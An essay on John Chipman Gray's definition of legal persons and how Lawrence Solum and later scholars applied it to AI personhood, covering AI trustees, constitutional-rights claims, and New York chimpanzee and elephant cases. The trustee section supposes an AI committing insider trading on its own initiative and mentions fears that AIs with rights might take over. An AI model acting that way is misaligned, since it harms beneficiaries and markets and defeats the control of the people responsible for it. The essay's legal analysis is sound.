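# John Chipman Gray's list of non-human legal persons and its use in arguments about AI personhood

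## Gray's definition of a legal person and the beings he tested it on

A legal person is a being or thing that can have rights and duties in law. Most legal persons are human beings, whom lawyers call natural persons. A company can also own a building, sign a lease and go to court over the rent, so the law treats it as a person too, and lawyers call such an organisation a juristic person. Legal systems have at various times given some of the same standing to gods, temples and ships, and since the early 1990s legal scholars have asked whether an artificial intelligence (AI) could have it as well.

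Writers on AI personhood keep returning to a list that John Chipman Gray, a Harvard law professor, published in a 1909 book. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum used it to open the legal discussion of AI personhood in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), which calls Gray's treatment the classical one. Gray wanted a definition of "person" that would fit any legal system, and he tested it on every kind of being that a legal system had treated as a person, or might. He was not thinking about machines. Some entries on his list describe what courts actually did, while others describe only what a legal system could do, and the difference matters for anyone arguing from them.

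### Gray and his book

Gray (1839–1915) served in the American Civil War, practised law in Boston and taught at Harvard from 1869. His subject was property, including trusts and future interests (rights to property that take effect later). He also knew Roman law. A former pupil, whose preface appears in a later reprint, Gray (1972), remembered that Gray's casebook on property opened each section with an untranslated Latin extract from Justinian's *Institutes*, the sixth-century Roman textbook.

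Gray's discussion of persons appears in *The Nature and Sources of the Law*, which grew out of lectures he gave at Columbia University in the spring of 1908. In the preface he wrote that his ideas had been in roughly their final shape for a dozen years, and that he doubted he would have published them without Columbia's invitation. The university's press published the first edition, Gray (1909). After Gray's death, his son Roland prepared the second edition, Gray (1921), from his father's notes. Most later writers, including Solum, cite the second edition, so page references to Gray are nearly always to that text.

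### The definition

Gray begins his second chapter, *Legal Persons*, by distinguishing the ordinary meaning of "person", a human being, from the technical meaning, "a subject of legal rights and duties". "Subject" here just means "holder". The definition doesn't require a body, a mind or membership of the human species, so anything to which a legal system gives rights and duties satisfies it.

Which beings count as legal persons under this definition depends on what counts as a legal right. Elsewhere in the book, in a chapter that an anthology reprints as *A Realist Conception of Law*, Gray defines the law as the rules that courts lay down for determining legal rights and duties. His example is a reservoir that bursts through nobody's negligence and floods a neighbour's land. Suppose a court in Utah, where the question has never come up before, makes the owner pay, and a court in Nevada refuses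 on the same facts. The neighbour then has a right to compensation in Utah but not in Nevada. Gray allows that one of the two rulings may be morally mistaken, but says it is still the law of that state. He adds that Nevada had no law on the matter before its court ruled.

The same reasoning applies to persons. On this view, whether a temple has rights depends on what the courts of a particular place do or did. Someone who thinks it absurd for a temple to have rights may have a good argument for changing the law, but that does not mean the temple had none. Gray could therefore discuss Roman, Greek, medieval and English practice together in one chapter without first asking which system had the right idea of a person.

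The definition joins rights and duties with an "and", but on page 27 Gray adds that someone with only rights or only duties is also a person. The animal-rights lawyer Steven Wise relies on this remark in *The Struggle for the Legal Rights of Nonhuman Animals Begins* to defend lawsuits on behalf of chimpanzees and elephants. Courts have since disagreed over whether a person must be able to bear duties. Taken literally, the remark has odd results, such as making a legal person of a slave whom the courts could punish but who could claim nothing from them. Wise, by contrast, uses "person" for those with the capacity for rights, and lists slaves among the human beings whom American law did not treat as persons.

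### Why a person needs a will

If a tenant stops paying, the landlord's right to the rent has no effect until the landlord decides to claim it. The tenant's duty can guide their conduct only if they understand what the law requires and decide to comply. Gray calls this capacity to decide "will", and most of the argument in his chapter on persons depends on it.

The reasoning is roughly that enforcing a right means calling on the courts, which is an act of will. Performing a duty is also an act of will, and it takes enough intelligence to know what the duty requires. A being without intelligence and will can do neither by itself. For it to have rights and duties, a human being has to decide in its place, and the court has to count that decision as the being's own. This is a legal fiction, something the law treats as true for a purpose although everyone knows it is not. Calling something a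 legal person therefore involves a fiction unless it has intelligence and will, which is the conclusion Solum finds on page 52.

An infant is the simplest case. Suppose that a six-month-old child inherits a house and the tenant stops paying rent. The rent belongs to the child, who doesn't know the house exists. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), Solum's online guide for law students, points out that an infant may be unable to sue in its own name. A guardian therefore decides that a lawsuit is worthwhile and brings it on the child's behalf. If the tenant has to pay, the money goes to the child, and the guardian may not keep it. Duties work the same way. When tax on the house falls due, the guardian decides to pay it out of the child's money. The rights and duties are really the child's, and the only fiction is that the child made the guardian's decisions.

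Gray did not use "fiction" as a pejorative. He adopted the German jurist Rudolf von Jhering's distinction between historic and dogmatic fictions. Judges use a historic fiction to introduce a new rule while appearing to keep an old one, as when Roman courts let a foreigner sue for theft by treating him as a citizen. A dogmatic fiction is a convenient way of arranging rules that lawyers already accept, and Gray thought such fictions compatible with "the most refined and most highly developed systems of Law". Attributed will, as in the guardian's case, seems to be a dogmatic fiction, because a lawyer who says that the infant sued deceives nobody and could describe the same events, at greater length, without the fiction.

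### The beings on the list

Gray starts with the normal adult, who has a will, so the law needs no fiction to treat them as a person. The table lists the other beings and things he considered. Its third column lists the human beings whose decisions would have to count, on his theory, as the decisions of that being or thing.

| Being or thing | Rights or duties | Whose will | Practice or possibility |
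|---|---|---|---|
| Infants and other human beings without a legal will | Both | A guardian's | Existing practice |
| Supernatural beings | Rights | That of the people who act for the god | Practice in several legal systems |
| Animals | Rights in theory; duties in early law | For rights, a human representative's; for duties, nobody's | Rights a possibility; duties apparently a past practice |
| Temples and church buildings | Rights | That of the people in charge of the building | Past practice |
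| Objects that courts punished | Duties | Nobody's | Past practice |
| Ships | Duties | That of the owner, or whoever defends the ship | Existing practice |
| Corporations and other juristic persons | Both | That of their members and officers | Existing practice |

### Human beings and gods

The human class includes "all living beings having a human form", normal or abnormal, in the vocabulary of the time. Membership does not depend on intelligence. An adult with a profound mental disability belongs as fully as any other adult, and the only difference is that a guardian has to supply the will.

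The word "living" excludes the dead. Even a last will and testament gives a corpse no rights, because the executors and heirs who enforce it are alive. The unborn are a harder case. A child has no will either shortly before birth or shortly after it, and Gray saw no difficulty in attributing a guardian's will to the child in both cases. Each legal system had to decide whether to do so. In *Byrn v. New York City Health & Hospitals Corp.* (1972), New York's highest court had to decide whether a fetus had a constitutional right to life. The court cited Gray's chapter and, as Wise recounts, treated legal personality as a policy determination that need not follow biology. It held that fetuses were human but were not legal persons.

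Gray saw "no difficulty in giving legal rights to a supernatural being", and he reported that several systems of law had recognised such beings as legal persons. If a worshipper leaves a field to a god, for example, the priests who look after it may decide to sue a neighbour who moves the fence. The court treats their decision as the god's, just as it treats a guardian's decision as the child's. Nobody doubts that the child exists, but the court can enforce the god's right to the field without deciding whether the god exists, because the arrangement doesn't require the god to do anything.

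Immediately after Gray's examples, Solum mentions a well-known one that he takes from the legal scholar Christopher Stone. In *Mullick v. Mullick*, a 1925 Indian case about who should have custody of a family's idol, an appellate court had a lawyer appointed to represent the idol itself. Gray had died ten years earlier, so the example is not his.

### Animals

Gray was more guarded about animals. In the modern law he knew, they had no rights, though they did have legal protection, for instance in statutes against cruelty. His theory of will gives a reason why such protection doesn't amount to a right. When somebody asks the state to enforce a statute that protects horses, the law regards that person as acting on their own will, or on the will of the state or some other organised body of human beings, and not on the horse's. Any right under the statute therefore belongs to those humans, even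 though the horse benefits. An infant's case is different because the guardian's decision counts as the child's, and the child is the one who sues.

A legal system could change this by letting a human being sue as the horse, and Gray accepts that some systems might have done something similar. He mentions the cats of ancient Egypt and the white elephants of Siam as possible examples, but does not describe an actual case. Wise quotes him as writing of "systems of law in which animals have legal rights" and as allowing that "animals may conceivably be legal persons", joining the two phrases from pages 42 and 43 and omitting the text between them. The phrases support Wise's main point, that nothing in the idea of a legal person excludes animals. They are weaker support for any claim about what courts have accepted, because Gray says only that animals may "conceivably" be legal persons.

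Gray is more willing to report that the law once treated animals as having duties. He writes that animals have no duties in modern law, but that in its early stages they "seem to have been regarded for some purposes" as having them, and were liable to punishment for a breach. The animal itself suffered the punishment, and no human's decision to obey or disobey was attributed to it.

### Temples, punished objects and ships

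Inanimate things appear on Gray's list in two roles, one of them as holders of rights. As Solum summarises page 46, Gray gives the temples of Rome and medieval church buildings as examples of things that had rights. People act for the building, as a guardian would. If someone steals its silver, the people who run the building can complain, and the court may treat the silver as the building's property and their complaint as the building's.

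Gray also reports that ancient Greek law and the English common law put duties on objects. According to *Prosecution of Animals and Lifeless Things*, a law review history of such trials, an Athenian murder case began with a summons before a magistrate called the King-archon and a proclamation in the marketplace warning the killer to keep away from temples and altars. The King-archon also heard cases against animals and lifeless things that had killed someone, and the Athenians put a guilty stone or piece of iron outside their borders. In England, an object that had caused a person's death, such as a cart, was called a deodand and was forfeit to the Crown. Parliament abolished this practice in 1846.

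The ship is the one inanimate thing on the list that courts still treat this way. In admiralty, the branch of law that deals with shipping, a claimant can bring a proceeding *in rem*, Latin for "against a thing", which is a lawsuit against the ship instead of its owner. If a foreign ship runs into a barge in Boston harbour and its owner lives in Genoa, an ordinary lawsuit may be impractical, because it needs a defendant whom the court can reach and the owner may never set foot in Massachusetts. But the ship is in the harbour, so the barge's owner files a claim against it by name, and an officer of the court seizes it, or "arrests" it in the language of admiralty. The court gives notice so that anyone with an interest in the ship can come forward to defend it. Usually the owner does, and can get the ship back in the meantime by putting up security for the claim. If nobody comes forward, or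 if the defence fails, the court can sell the ship and pay the claimant from the proceeds. *Unexpected Things That Are People*, an essay for general readers on examples much like Gray's, also explains the practice by the difficulty of reaching a faraway owner. Admiralty lawyers use stronger language than convenience requires, and Solum notes that a court can find the ship "guilty".

Gray was uneasy about this whole group because of the duties. A right for a temple is useful because somebody can then protect the temple. A duty is supposed to influence what its holder does, and Gray could not see the point of imposing one on a thing that can neither understand the law nor act on it. Solum cites pages 48, 49 and 53 for this doubt. The doubt seems much stronger against the Athenian stone than against the ship. Carrying a stone over the border changes nobody's behaviour, whatever it did for the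 city's religious feelings. A shipowner who stands to lose the ship has good reason to hire a careful captain, so the ship's "duty" does influence conduct, though only the owner's and the captain's. A follower of Gray could say that people who own ships may lose them when the ships do damage, without calling the ship a person.

### Corporations

Business corporations and government bodies are the most familiar juristic persons, and their legal status was as settled in Gray's day as it is now. They own property, make contracts, sue and pay damages, so they have both rights and duties. When a company's directors vote to buy land, the law treats their vote as the company's decision.

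A corporation acts through people much as an infant acts through a guardian, but the guardian's decision can be attributed to a real child. Without the shareholders, directors and staff, it is hard to say what a corporation's decision would belong to. As Solum reads pages 50 and 51, Gray's answer was that even a corporation reduces to relations between the people who own its stock, manage it and so on. Some German jurists of the period held that a corporation was a real being with a real will, while others called it a pure fiction. Gray thought the choice made no practical difference, since courts would impose the same duties under either theory and the same people would have to carry them out.

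### Gray and Salmond

Later writers often cite Gray together with John Salmond, the New Zealand judge and scholar whose *Jurisprudence* first appeared in 1902. The two are easy to confuse, and their definitions are close. Salmond defines a person, in the version that Wise quotes, as "any being whom the law regards as capable of rights or duties". The word "or" means that a being capable of either one is a person, a point Gray makes in a separate remark rather than in his definition.

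Gray and Salmond differ over what has to be true before the law can make something a person. *Can Nature Hold Rights?*, an article on legal rights for the environment, names Salmond as an early source of the view that almost anything can be a legal person if a legislature or another suitable authority decides it is. Gray comes close to this view when he writes about gods and cats, but he repeatedly asks who will decide for a being that cannot decide for itself. Where he finds nobody, as with the stone, he doubts that there is any point in making it a legal person. Salmond also gives dead men and the unborn their own sections, next to one on the lower animals, whereas Gray treats the dead and the unborn briefly under the heading of human beings.

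## How Lawrence Solum applied Gray to AI in 1992

By 1992, philosophers had spent four decades arguing about whether a machine could think. Solum, then a professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, suggested putting the question to an imaginary court. Suppose someone tries to appoint an AI as a trustee, or an AI sues its owner for its freedom. The judge has to rule, and needs to know which of the philosophers' arguments make a practical difference. Solum calls this asking for the "cash value" of the arguments, and he hypothesizes that only some of them make such a difference.

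### Moving the debate into court

Two thought experiments dominated the debate. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing imagined a questioner who exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He proposed asking whether the machine could fool questioners about half the time, instead of asking whether it could think. The philosopher John Searle replied with the "Chinese Room", in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rule book written in English. People outside are convinced that somebody inside understands Chinese, but nobody does. Searle concluded that running a program can't by itself amount to understanding.

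Solum objects that nothing depends on the result of Turing's test. In his view it is a parlour game, and philosophers responded to it with stranger thought experiments. A lawsuit, by contrast, has consequences. A judge also has to fit the ruling to earlier cases, statutes and the constitution, so an answer about AI must be consistent with what courts have said about other persons. Solum is more cautious about this second advantage of the legal setting, and warns in a footnote that a long-standing legal rule may still be morally wrong.

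The model for this approach was Christopher Stone's *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), which seriously proposed that forests, oceans and rivers should have legal rights. In footnote 26, Stone limits the article to natural objects other than animals, but trusts readers to see where the analysis might help with "humanoids, computers, and so forth". Although the footnote contains nothing more about computers, Solum calls it the earliest discussion of the subject by a legal thinker that he knew of. He adds that Stone returned to the subject in a 1987 book, asking whether a robot should have standing, the right to bring a lawsuit.

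In the pages before the footnote, Stone lists ships, corporations and nation-states among the holders of rights, much as Gray had done, but doesn't cite Gray. Stone argues that each extension of rights to a new kind of being seemed "a bit unthinkable" until it happened. Solum's approach to the AI debate therefore draws more on Stone, though his definition of a person comes from Gray.

### What Solum took from Gray

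Solum discusses Gray on pages 1238 to 1240. He quotes Gray's definition of a legal person, then says that whether something should be one reduces to whether it can and should have a set of legal rights and duties. Gray's definition can be used to recognise a legal person in any legal system, but Solum's "should" shifts the emphasis to what a court ought to do with a new candidate.

Solum adds that different kinds of legal person, such as corporations and human beings, have different bundles of rights and duties, though a legal person can usually own property, sue and be sued. A court could therefore recognise an AI as a person for one purpose without giving it all the rights and duties of a human being.

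Solum then briefly covers Gray's examples of temples, churches, punished objects, ships and corporations. He repeats Gray's doubt about things having duties and his view that a corporation reduces to relations among humans. Solum turns last to "intelligence" and "will", and comments that whether an AI could have them is part of the AI debate.

In these pages, Solum leaves out three of Gray's classes: human beings who need a guardian, animals, and supernatural beings, unless the family idol he borrows from Stone counts as a god. Without the example of the infant and its guardian, a reader could think Gray required every legal person to have intelligence and will. Gray used them only to decide whether a fiction was involved. On his theory, an AI with neither could still have rights if a human being made its decisions and the court treated them as the AI's own.

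### The corrections in notes 28 and 33

In note 28 Solum qualifies his statement that personhood depends on whether the being itself should have rights and duties. He credits Stone with observing that a legal system may call X a person to give rights to Y. For example, if a court treats a fetus as a person, its parents may be able to sue whoever injured it. By the same reasoning, a court might recognise an AI as a person purely for the benefit of the people who deal with it.

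Solum answers Gray's doubt about duties in note 33. He imagines a legal system that makes a tree liable for damage from a falling branch, so that a human being has a reason to call the tree trimmers. The duty works through the tree's owner, as a ship's duty works through the shipowner.

That reply works only when the person who would lose could have prevented the harm. Stone describes *United States v. Cargo of the Brig Malek Adhel* (1844), in which pirates had seized a ship and used it without its owners' knowledge. The government condemned and sold the ship anyway. The Supreme Court rejected the owners' objection, reasoning that the proceeding was against the vessel for its own offence. It is hard to see what the owners should have done differently. A company that can inspect and retrain its AI is like the tree's owner, but if a stranger has hijacked the AI, the company looks more like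 the ship's owners.

### Intelligence and will as two test cases

Solum's two scenarios correspond to Gray's two attributes, intelligence and will. He presents the trustee scenario as a test of competence, or "intelligence" in the sense of a capacity to perform complex actions. The constitutional-rights scenario is a test of intentionality and consciousness, which he calls "will", though only "in a sense". Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean that a thought is about something, as a belief can be about the weather.

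The qualification is needed because Gray meant less by "will" than consciousness. A trustee who decides to sue a debtor exercises will in Gray's sense, whether or not the trustee is conscious. An AI that did the whole of a trustee's job would therefore seem to have both of Gray's attributes even if it weren't conscious. Solum doesn't cite Gray again after page 1240, so his match between will and consciousness rests on a short parenthesis.

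### An AI as trustee

A trustee holds property for the benefit of someone else, the beneficiary, on terms set by the trust's creator, the settlor. Solum imagines AI taking over this job in three stages.

1. A program helps a human trustee to run a large number of simple trusts. It places orders for shares, pays the beneficiaries, files the tax return and changes the payments when a beneficiary dies. The human makes the final investment decisions and checks that the program has followed the terms.
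2. Programs become better investors than people. Trusts do worse when the human overrides the program, so settlors instruct their trustees to follow its advice. One person can now look after thousands of trusts, mainly by signing what the program prepares, and when a beneficiary threatens to sue, the program drafts the letter to the lawyers as well.
3. A settlor names the program itself as trustee. The settlor may want to save the human's fee, or may fear that a human will embezzle the money or overrule the program and lose it.

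Only the last stage raises a new legal question. Solum thinks a court would probably treat the program at stage two as the trustee's instrument. At stage three, he assumes that a company owns the hardware and software. He doesn't think this would bar the AI from serving as trustee, since shareholders own corporations and corporations serve as trustees. The *Restatement (Second) of Trusts*, a standard summary of American trust law, allows governments and corporations to be trustees, as well as human beings. But human directors run corporations, so this doesn't settle whether an AI acting alone could be a trustee.

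Solum considers the "responsibility objection" that an AI could not answer for its failures as a trustee. A trustee who invests carelessly has to compensate the trust, and an AI has no money of its own. Solum replies that an AI could buy insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a human trustee could. But insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and nobody can jail a program. Whether that matters depends on why courts punish people. If they punish to deter, a program that cannot steal does not need to be deterred, and Solum counts this in its favour. He admits in a footnote that a sufficiently complex AI might commit a crime on its own initiative, for instance by trading on inside information it had picked up from other AIs.

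Solum has more trouble with other theories of punishment. It makes little sense to say that a program for running trusts deserves to suffer, or that the public would learn anything from seeing it switched off. Solum isn't satisfied with the answer that, under these theories, the program should simply go unpunished. He argues that people's ideas of competence are tied to their ideas of responsibility and desert, and he calls the difficulty a deep problem for the AI trustee. He also points out that courts convict corporations, which may not deserve punishment either.

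*From Deep Blue to Deep Learning* (2016), a later essay, revisits both scenarios using Solum's framework rather than drawing directly on Gray. It suggests that people could modify an errant AI, isolate it from networks or delete it. These measures would protect future beneficiaries, but a beneficiary who had already lost money would still need the insurance.

Solum's "judgment objection" is that following a program, however elaborate, is different from exercising judgment. In an example he takes from the *Restatement*, a settlor directs the trustee to buy bonds of the Imperial Russian government, and then a revolution makes them worthless. A sensible trustee would stop buying, but an AI might keep buying and treat the low prices as bargains. The settlor could try to foresee such changes, or provide for a human to step in, but the AI would still have to notice that something important had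 happened. Programs in 1992 were bad at this. AI researchers called it the frame problem, and Solum leaves open whether they would solve it.

A trustee also needs a sense of fairness. One beneficiary may receive the income for life while another waits to inherit the capital, and an unexpected illness may give the first a claim to more at the second's expense. In a lawsuit, the trustee has to judge whether to settle and whether its lawyers are running up the bill. Solum warns against romanticising human trustees, who often decide these things badly. He also suggests that the AI could follow its lawyers' advice, a human could replace it until the lawsuit ended, or a court could appoint a guardian *ad litem*, a person who conducts a lawsuit for someone who can't. With a guardian, the AI would be in the same position as the infant in Gray's account, although Solum doesn't make the comparison.

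Given these devices, one could object that the human in reserve is the real trustee. Solum asks the reader to imagine a settlor who appoints a friend as trustee, on the understanding that a lawyer will take over if there is trouble. If no trouble comes, nobody would say that the unknown lawyer had been the trustee all along. Likewise, an AI that ran thousands of trusts and handed over a few would be the trustee of the rest. Solum's answer seems right, and it fits Gray's theory because the decisions that count are those somebody actually makes.

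Solum concludes that an AI would have to handle new situations, questions of fairness and litigation before it could serve as a trustee at all, because American law had no category of trustee for simple trusts only. Lawmakers could create a limited kind of trustee, but he thinks they shouldn't if it would leave a trust with no one able to handle an unexpected lawsuit. In his view, they should judge an AI by whether it can do the job and don't need to ask about its inner life.

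*From Deep Blue to Deep Learning* says the scenarios show that an AI might take on legal duties without having legal rights. That is true of constitutional rights, but a trustee holds legal title to the trust property, so an AI trustee would have at least some rights, which it would hold for other people's benefit.

Solum began from the premise that no existing program had capacities that would justify a serious judicial inquiry into personhood. That premise is now out of date about competence, since AI agents in 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But this competence is little evidence of consciousness, which is at issue in his other scenario.

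### An AI that claims constitutional rights

The other scenario is set further in the future. AIs manage factories, invent things and write best-selling romance novels, and people deal with them every day as independent, intelligent beings. One AI claims that it is a person and that nobody may own it, citing the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States. A lawyer files a civil rights action against its owner.

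Some constitutional rights for AIs would be easy to justify. If free speech is valuable because it produces useful information, human beings might gain from letting AIs speak freely. As in note 28, rights for X would serve the interests of Y. Solum puts this justification aside because he wants to know whether an AI should have rights for its own sake.

Solum keeps moral rights separate from legal rights. In note 36 he observes that corporations have constitutional rights to free speech and due process, but that this doesn't mean they have equivalent moral rights. Nor does a being's moral right automatically show that it should have a legal one, though the same facts may bear on both. An AI trustee could therefore be a legal person even if nobody owed it any moral consideration.

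The owner's lawyer might begin by arguing that only human beings can hold such rights. Corporations hold some, but Solum refuses to use them as support for the AI, because a corporation may be no more than a placeholder for the rights of human beings. Taking its property injures its shareholders. This is close to Gray's reduction of the corporation, and here it counts against the AI, which has no shareholders whose rights it could hold. Solum replies to the lawyer that the concept of a person could change once people lived among AIs with many human qualities. He compares refusing AIs rights purely out of human self-interest to the slave owners' argument that rights for slaves were not in white people's interest. But he admits he doesn't know how to answer someone who insists that being human is itself the deepest reason for protecting people. He also says that people who believe AIs with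 rights might take over should not build them.

The lawyer might next argue that an AI lacks something essential. Solum considers six candidates. He rejects arguments about souls because a court in a society of many faiths shouldn't rest its decision on a contested theological premise, and he treats arguments about what makes a life good in much the same way. For consciousness, intentionality, feelings and free will, he instead asks what a court would do with the evidence.

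Solum imagines the AI testifying that it is conscious. The owner's lawyer argues that it only behaves as if it were, and the AI's lawyer replies that nobody can directly observe another person's consciousness either. Solum accepts a presumption against the AI because, as far as anyone knows, only brains have ever produced consciousness. He thinks the AI could overcome this presumption if jurors were used to meeting AIs that behaved as only conscious beings do. He expects the same of intentionality. Nobody credits a thermostat with beliefs, even though it acts as if it knew that the room was cold, but Solum thinks Searle's Chinese Room argument wouldn't persuade jurors who dealt daily with machines that behaved as subtly as humans.

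Solum leaves it to science whether feelings depend on hormones or are a control system that any mind with several goals needs. On free will, he says human actions have causes too, and that an action is free if it results from conscious reasoning and deliberation. An engineer could perhaps fit an AI with a device that forced it to obey. But if someone put such a device in some people's brains, the people without one would still be persons.

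One objection is that a simulation isn't the real thing, just as a simulated earthquake isn't an earthquake. Solum answers that an AI, unlike a simulated earthquake, could take a human being's place in the world, for example as a trustee. He treats behaviour as good evidence of a mind, but concedes that scientists might one day understand how brains produce consciousness and find that a particular AI had only the outward signs of it. This concession weakens his reliance on jurors' everyday experience, because a good imitation would also behave convincingly.

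Finally, the owner's lawyer could argue that whoever makes a thing owns it. The argument comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who held that people own what they produce by their labour. Solum replies that parents make their children but don't own them, and that if scientists built a human being from raw chemicals, that person wouldn't be a slave either. A court would therefore have to decide whether the AI was entitled to be treated as a person before it could accept the property argument. Even if AIs did start out as property, their owners could free them.

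### Solum's conclusion and the 2004 restatement

Solum leaves open whether AIs should ever have constitutional rights. He thinks there would be very good reason to treat them as persons if they behaved in the right way and cognitive science showed that the processes behind the behaviour were relatively similar to those in human minds. In 1992 people had neither the experience nor the science to decide, and he didn't expect an answer until life with AIs made the question urgent. He also concludes that judges in disputes about abortion, the end of life and animals should avoid grand theories of the person and look for common ground.

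Solum returned to Gray in the Legal Theory Lexicon's *Personhood* (2004), which repeats the 1992 passage almost word for word but omits the footnotes. Students who meet Gray there read that personhood reduces to whether the being itself should have rights and duties, without the note in which Solum called that statement "not quite correct". They also see Gray's doubt about duties without the reply about the tree. *Personhood* adds that theorists disagree about whether a corporation could have intelligence and will of its own. It also separates legal persons from natural and moral ones, and lists intelligence, autonomy, communication and self-awareness as possible criteria for being a moral person.

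## Whether the law can make anything a person, and whether a person must bear duties

Solum asked whether an AI can have legal rights and duties, and whether it should. The first question is easy for anyone who takes Gray's definition at face value. If a state legislature passes a statute that lets an AI own a bank account, sue customers who don't pay it and be sued by people it harms, and judges enforce that statute, the AI has legal rights and duties, so it is a legal person. A critic who denied that it was really a person would still agree with the judges about who owns the account and who owes money to whom.

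Matthew Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), a law review article, calls this view the orthodox theory and traces it to Gray. Liebman writes that if a legal system gave rights or duties to God, elephants or computers, there would be nothing incongruous about calling them legal persons. Gray would also have asked who decides for such a being, but an AI that could choose to sue a customer might not need anyone to do so.

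### From Dewey to the animal cases

The American philosopher John Dewey defended a similar view in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality* (1926). He started from the English legal historian F. W. Maitland's description of the corporation as a "right-and-duty-bearing unit" rather than from Gray's work. Dewey proposed that lawyers use "person" to mean nothing more than such a unit. A lawyer can call a company a person without implying that it has a mind, just as people call a wine dry without expecting it to have the properties of dry solids.

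Dewey was arguing against theorists who first looked for some essence, such as a will, that every person must have. He pointed out that judges decide cases without agreeing on what this essence is. He considered the objection that, without an essence, molecules, trees and tables would be as good candidates for personhood as people and companies. He answered by defining a person by the consequences of having rights and duties, which change what people and companies do but would not change how a tree behaves.

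An AI agent does better on this test than most of the things on Gray's list, since it can read a rule about customers' data and change its behavior. But if the test counts only changes in the candidate's own behavior, it also excludes a newborn baby, who behaves the same with or without an inheritance. The test works better if it also counts changes in how other people treat the candidate, but then a tree with a guardian passes too, because loggers will leave it alone.

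New York's highest court applied the theory in *Byrn* (1972), where it called personhood a policy determination and refused it to fetuses. According to Wise, the judges cited Gray along with the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen and others. They reasoned that making something a legal person means only giving it a legal person's rights and privileges, and that a human being who is a legal person for one purpose need not be one for every purpose. Because the fetuses lost, the case helps an AI's lawyer only by showing that the question is open.

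Wise used Gray and *Byrn* to argue that animals can be legal persons. His organisation, the Nonhuman Rights Project, brought its lawsuits through *habeas corpus*, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention. He also argued that New York's legislature had already made the policy choice to treat pets as persons in 1996, when it allowed pets to be beneficiaries of trusts, because only persons can be beneficiaries. This argument is weaker than the general one, because the legislature may have made an exception to the rule about beneficiaries.

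### Two applications to AI

Stephen Martin's *Legal Personhood for Digital Minds* (2025), a series of online essays about American law, opens with Gray's definition. One of the essays, *Legal Personhood* (2025), builds on that definition using bundles of rights and duties, much as Solum had. (The legal philosopher Visa Kurki uses the name "bundle theory" for a rival to Gray's definition.) Some rights and duties in a bundle come together, so anyone who can sue and have a court enforce the judgment must also obey the court when sued. A person has some bundles by default and takes on others by choice, such as by signing a contract.

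A court using this approach could ask whether an AI should be able to make a contract, and which duties would have to come with it. But Martin accepts that infants have rights without matching duties, so the bundles describe how the law usually works and don't show that every right needs a duty. One reader objected that courts look at what a candidate is capable of, and that the bundle is just a convenient checklist. Martin replied that he meant bundles as a way of analysing personhood.

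Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies at the Wharton School, starts from Dewey and doesn't cite Gray. In *People and Persons* (2026), he distinguishes people, who are members of the human species, from persons, which the law creates and gives rights, "often but not always" with duties. He thinks lawyers who forget the difference have given corporations too much, including constitutional free speech rights, and forests and rivers too little.

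Orts nevertheless doubts that AI should have legal personality. Living humans make up at least part of a corporation, while an AI, as he describes it, processes what humans wrote or made in the past. He doesn't think an AI's cognitive ability is reason enough to protect it. He would make the companies that produce AI and the people who use it strictly liable, meaning liable even if they weren't careless, as the common law does with keepers of dangerous animals. Orts therefore accepts that the law could make an AI a person but argues that it shouldn't. His contrast with the corporation can't be the whole reason, since no humans make up a river either. He seems to treat the two differently because he wants rivers protected and sees AI as something people need protection from.

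### Whether the definition is circular

Gray's definition gives a judge little help in deciding whether an AI is a person. Under it, the AI is a person if it has rights and duties, but the parties are arguing about whether it has them. Dewey conceded this about his own version, which he called "truistic, tautological". He wrote that calling something a person implies only that it has the rights and duties that courts find it to have.

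The legal scholar Nadia Banteka, who cites Gray's definition as the classical one, found a related problem in a 2021 study of American cases going back to 1809. Judges deciding whether something was a person often asked whether it could sue, make contracts or claim constitutional rights. But normally only a legal person can do these things. A judge who reasons this way will conclude that an AI isn't a person because it can't sue, when it can't sue only because the law doesn't already treat it as a person. Banteka found no consistent approach in the cases, and concluded that they don't support personhood for AI.

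The circularity is a serious fault in a test for new candidates, but less so in a definition, which only has to say what the word means. "A spouse is someone who is married" is a good definition, even though it doesn't help anyone choose a spouse. Defenders of the orthodox theory can reply that the choice of who counts as a person has to rest on the purposes that personhood would serve. *Byrn* suggests this by calling the choice one of policy, and so does Solum's "should". For an AI, the purpose might be to compensate its victims, or to protect the AI for its own sake if it can suffer. These purposes require different bundles of rights and duties. Compensation requires that the AI can be sued and has money, while an AI that can suffer might need protection from its owner but no money of its own.

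### The New York courts on duties

A 2014 ruling about Tommy, a chimpanzee kept in upstate New York, challenged Gray's remark that someone with only rights is still a person. In *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, a state appeals court refused to free Tommy because chimpanzees can't bear legal duties or be held accountable for what they do. The judges relied on the idea of a social contract, in which society gives its members rights and they accept responsibilities in return. Wise's *A New York Appellate Court Takes a First Swing at Chimpanzee Personhood* calls the duty requirement unprecedented.

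The judges also said that rights and duties are "correlative", meaning that they come in pairs. But the right and the duty in a pair usually belong to different people. A landlord's right to the rent is paired with the tenant's duty to pay it. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Happy Appellate Brief July 2020* (2020) argues that the court also chose the wrong kind of right. Lawyers call the landlord's right a claim, and the brief treats bodily liberty as an immunity, which protects its holder against other people's legal power. The pairing doesn't require the holder of either kind of right to have duties. The social contract is a better argument for the court, because a bargain places obligations on both sides.

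Wise answered that millions of Americans can't bear duties and are still persons. Eugene Fahey, a judge on New York's highest court, made the same point in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery* (2018). He agreed that the court shouldn't hear a later appeal about Tommy and another chimpanzee, but he criticised the reasoning about duties. He observed that infants and comatose adults can't bear duties either, and that nobody thinks it improper to seek *habeas corpus* for one's infant child.

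On Gray's account, an infant does have duties, which a guardian performs. Infants are therefore a counterexample to a rule that a person must be able to carry out duties alone, but not to a rule that a person must have duties that somebody can carry out. An animal with money in trust and a human representative might also satisfy the second rule.

New York's highest court returned to the subject in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022), which concerned Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. The majority wrote that personhood is "often connected with" the capacity to assume duties, citing earlier animal cases and a law dictionary, but not Gray. It dealt with infants by comparing species, saying that humans as a species can accept duties while animals can't, either individually or collectively. Corporations, it said, bear duties in exchange for their rights. The majority also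 feared that a ruling for Happy would disrupt farming, medical research and pet ownership. Two judges dissented.

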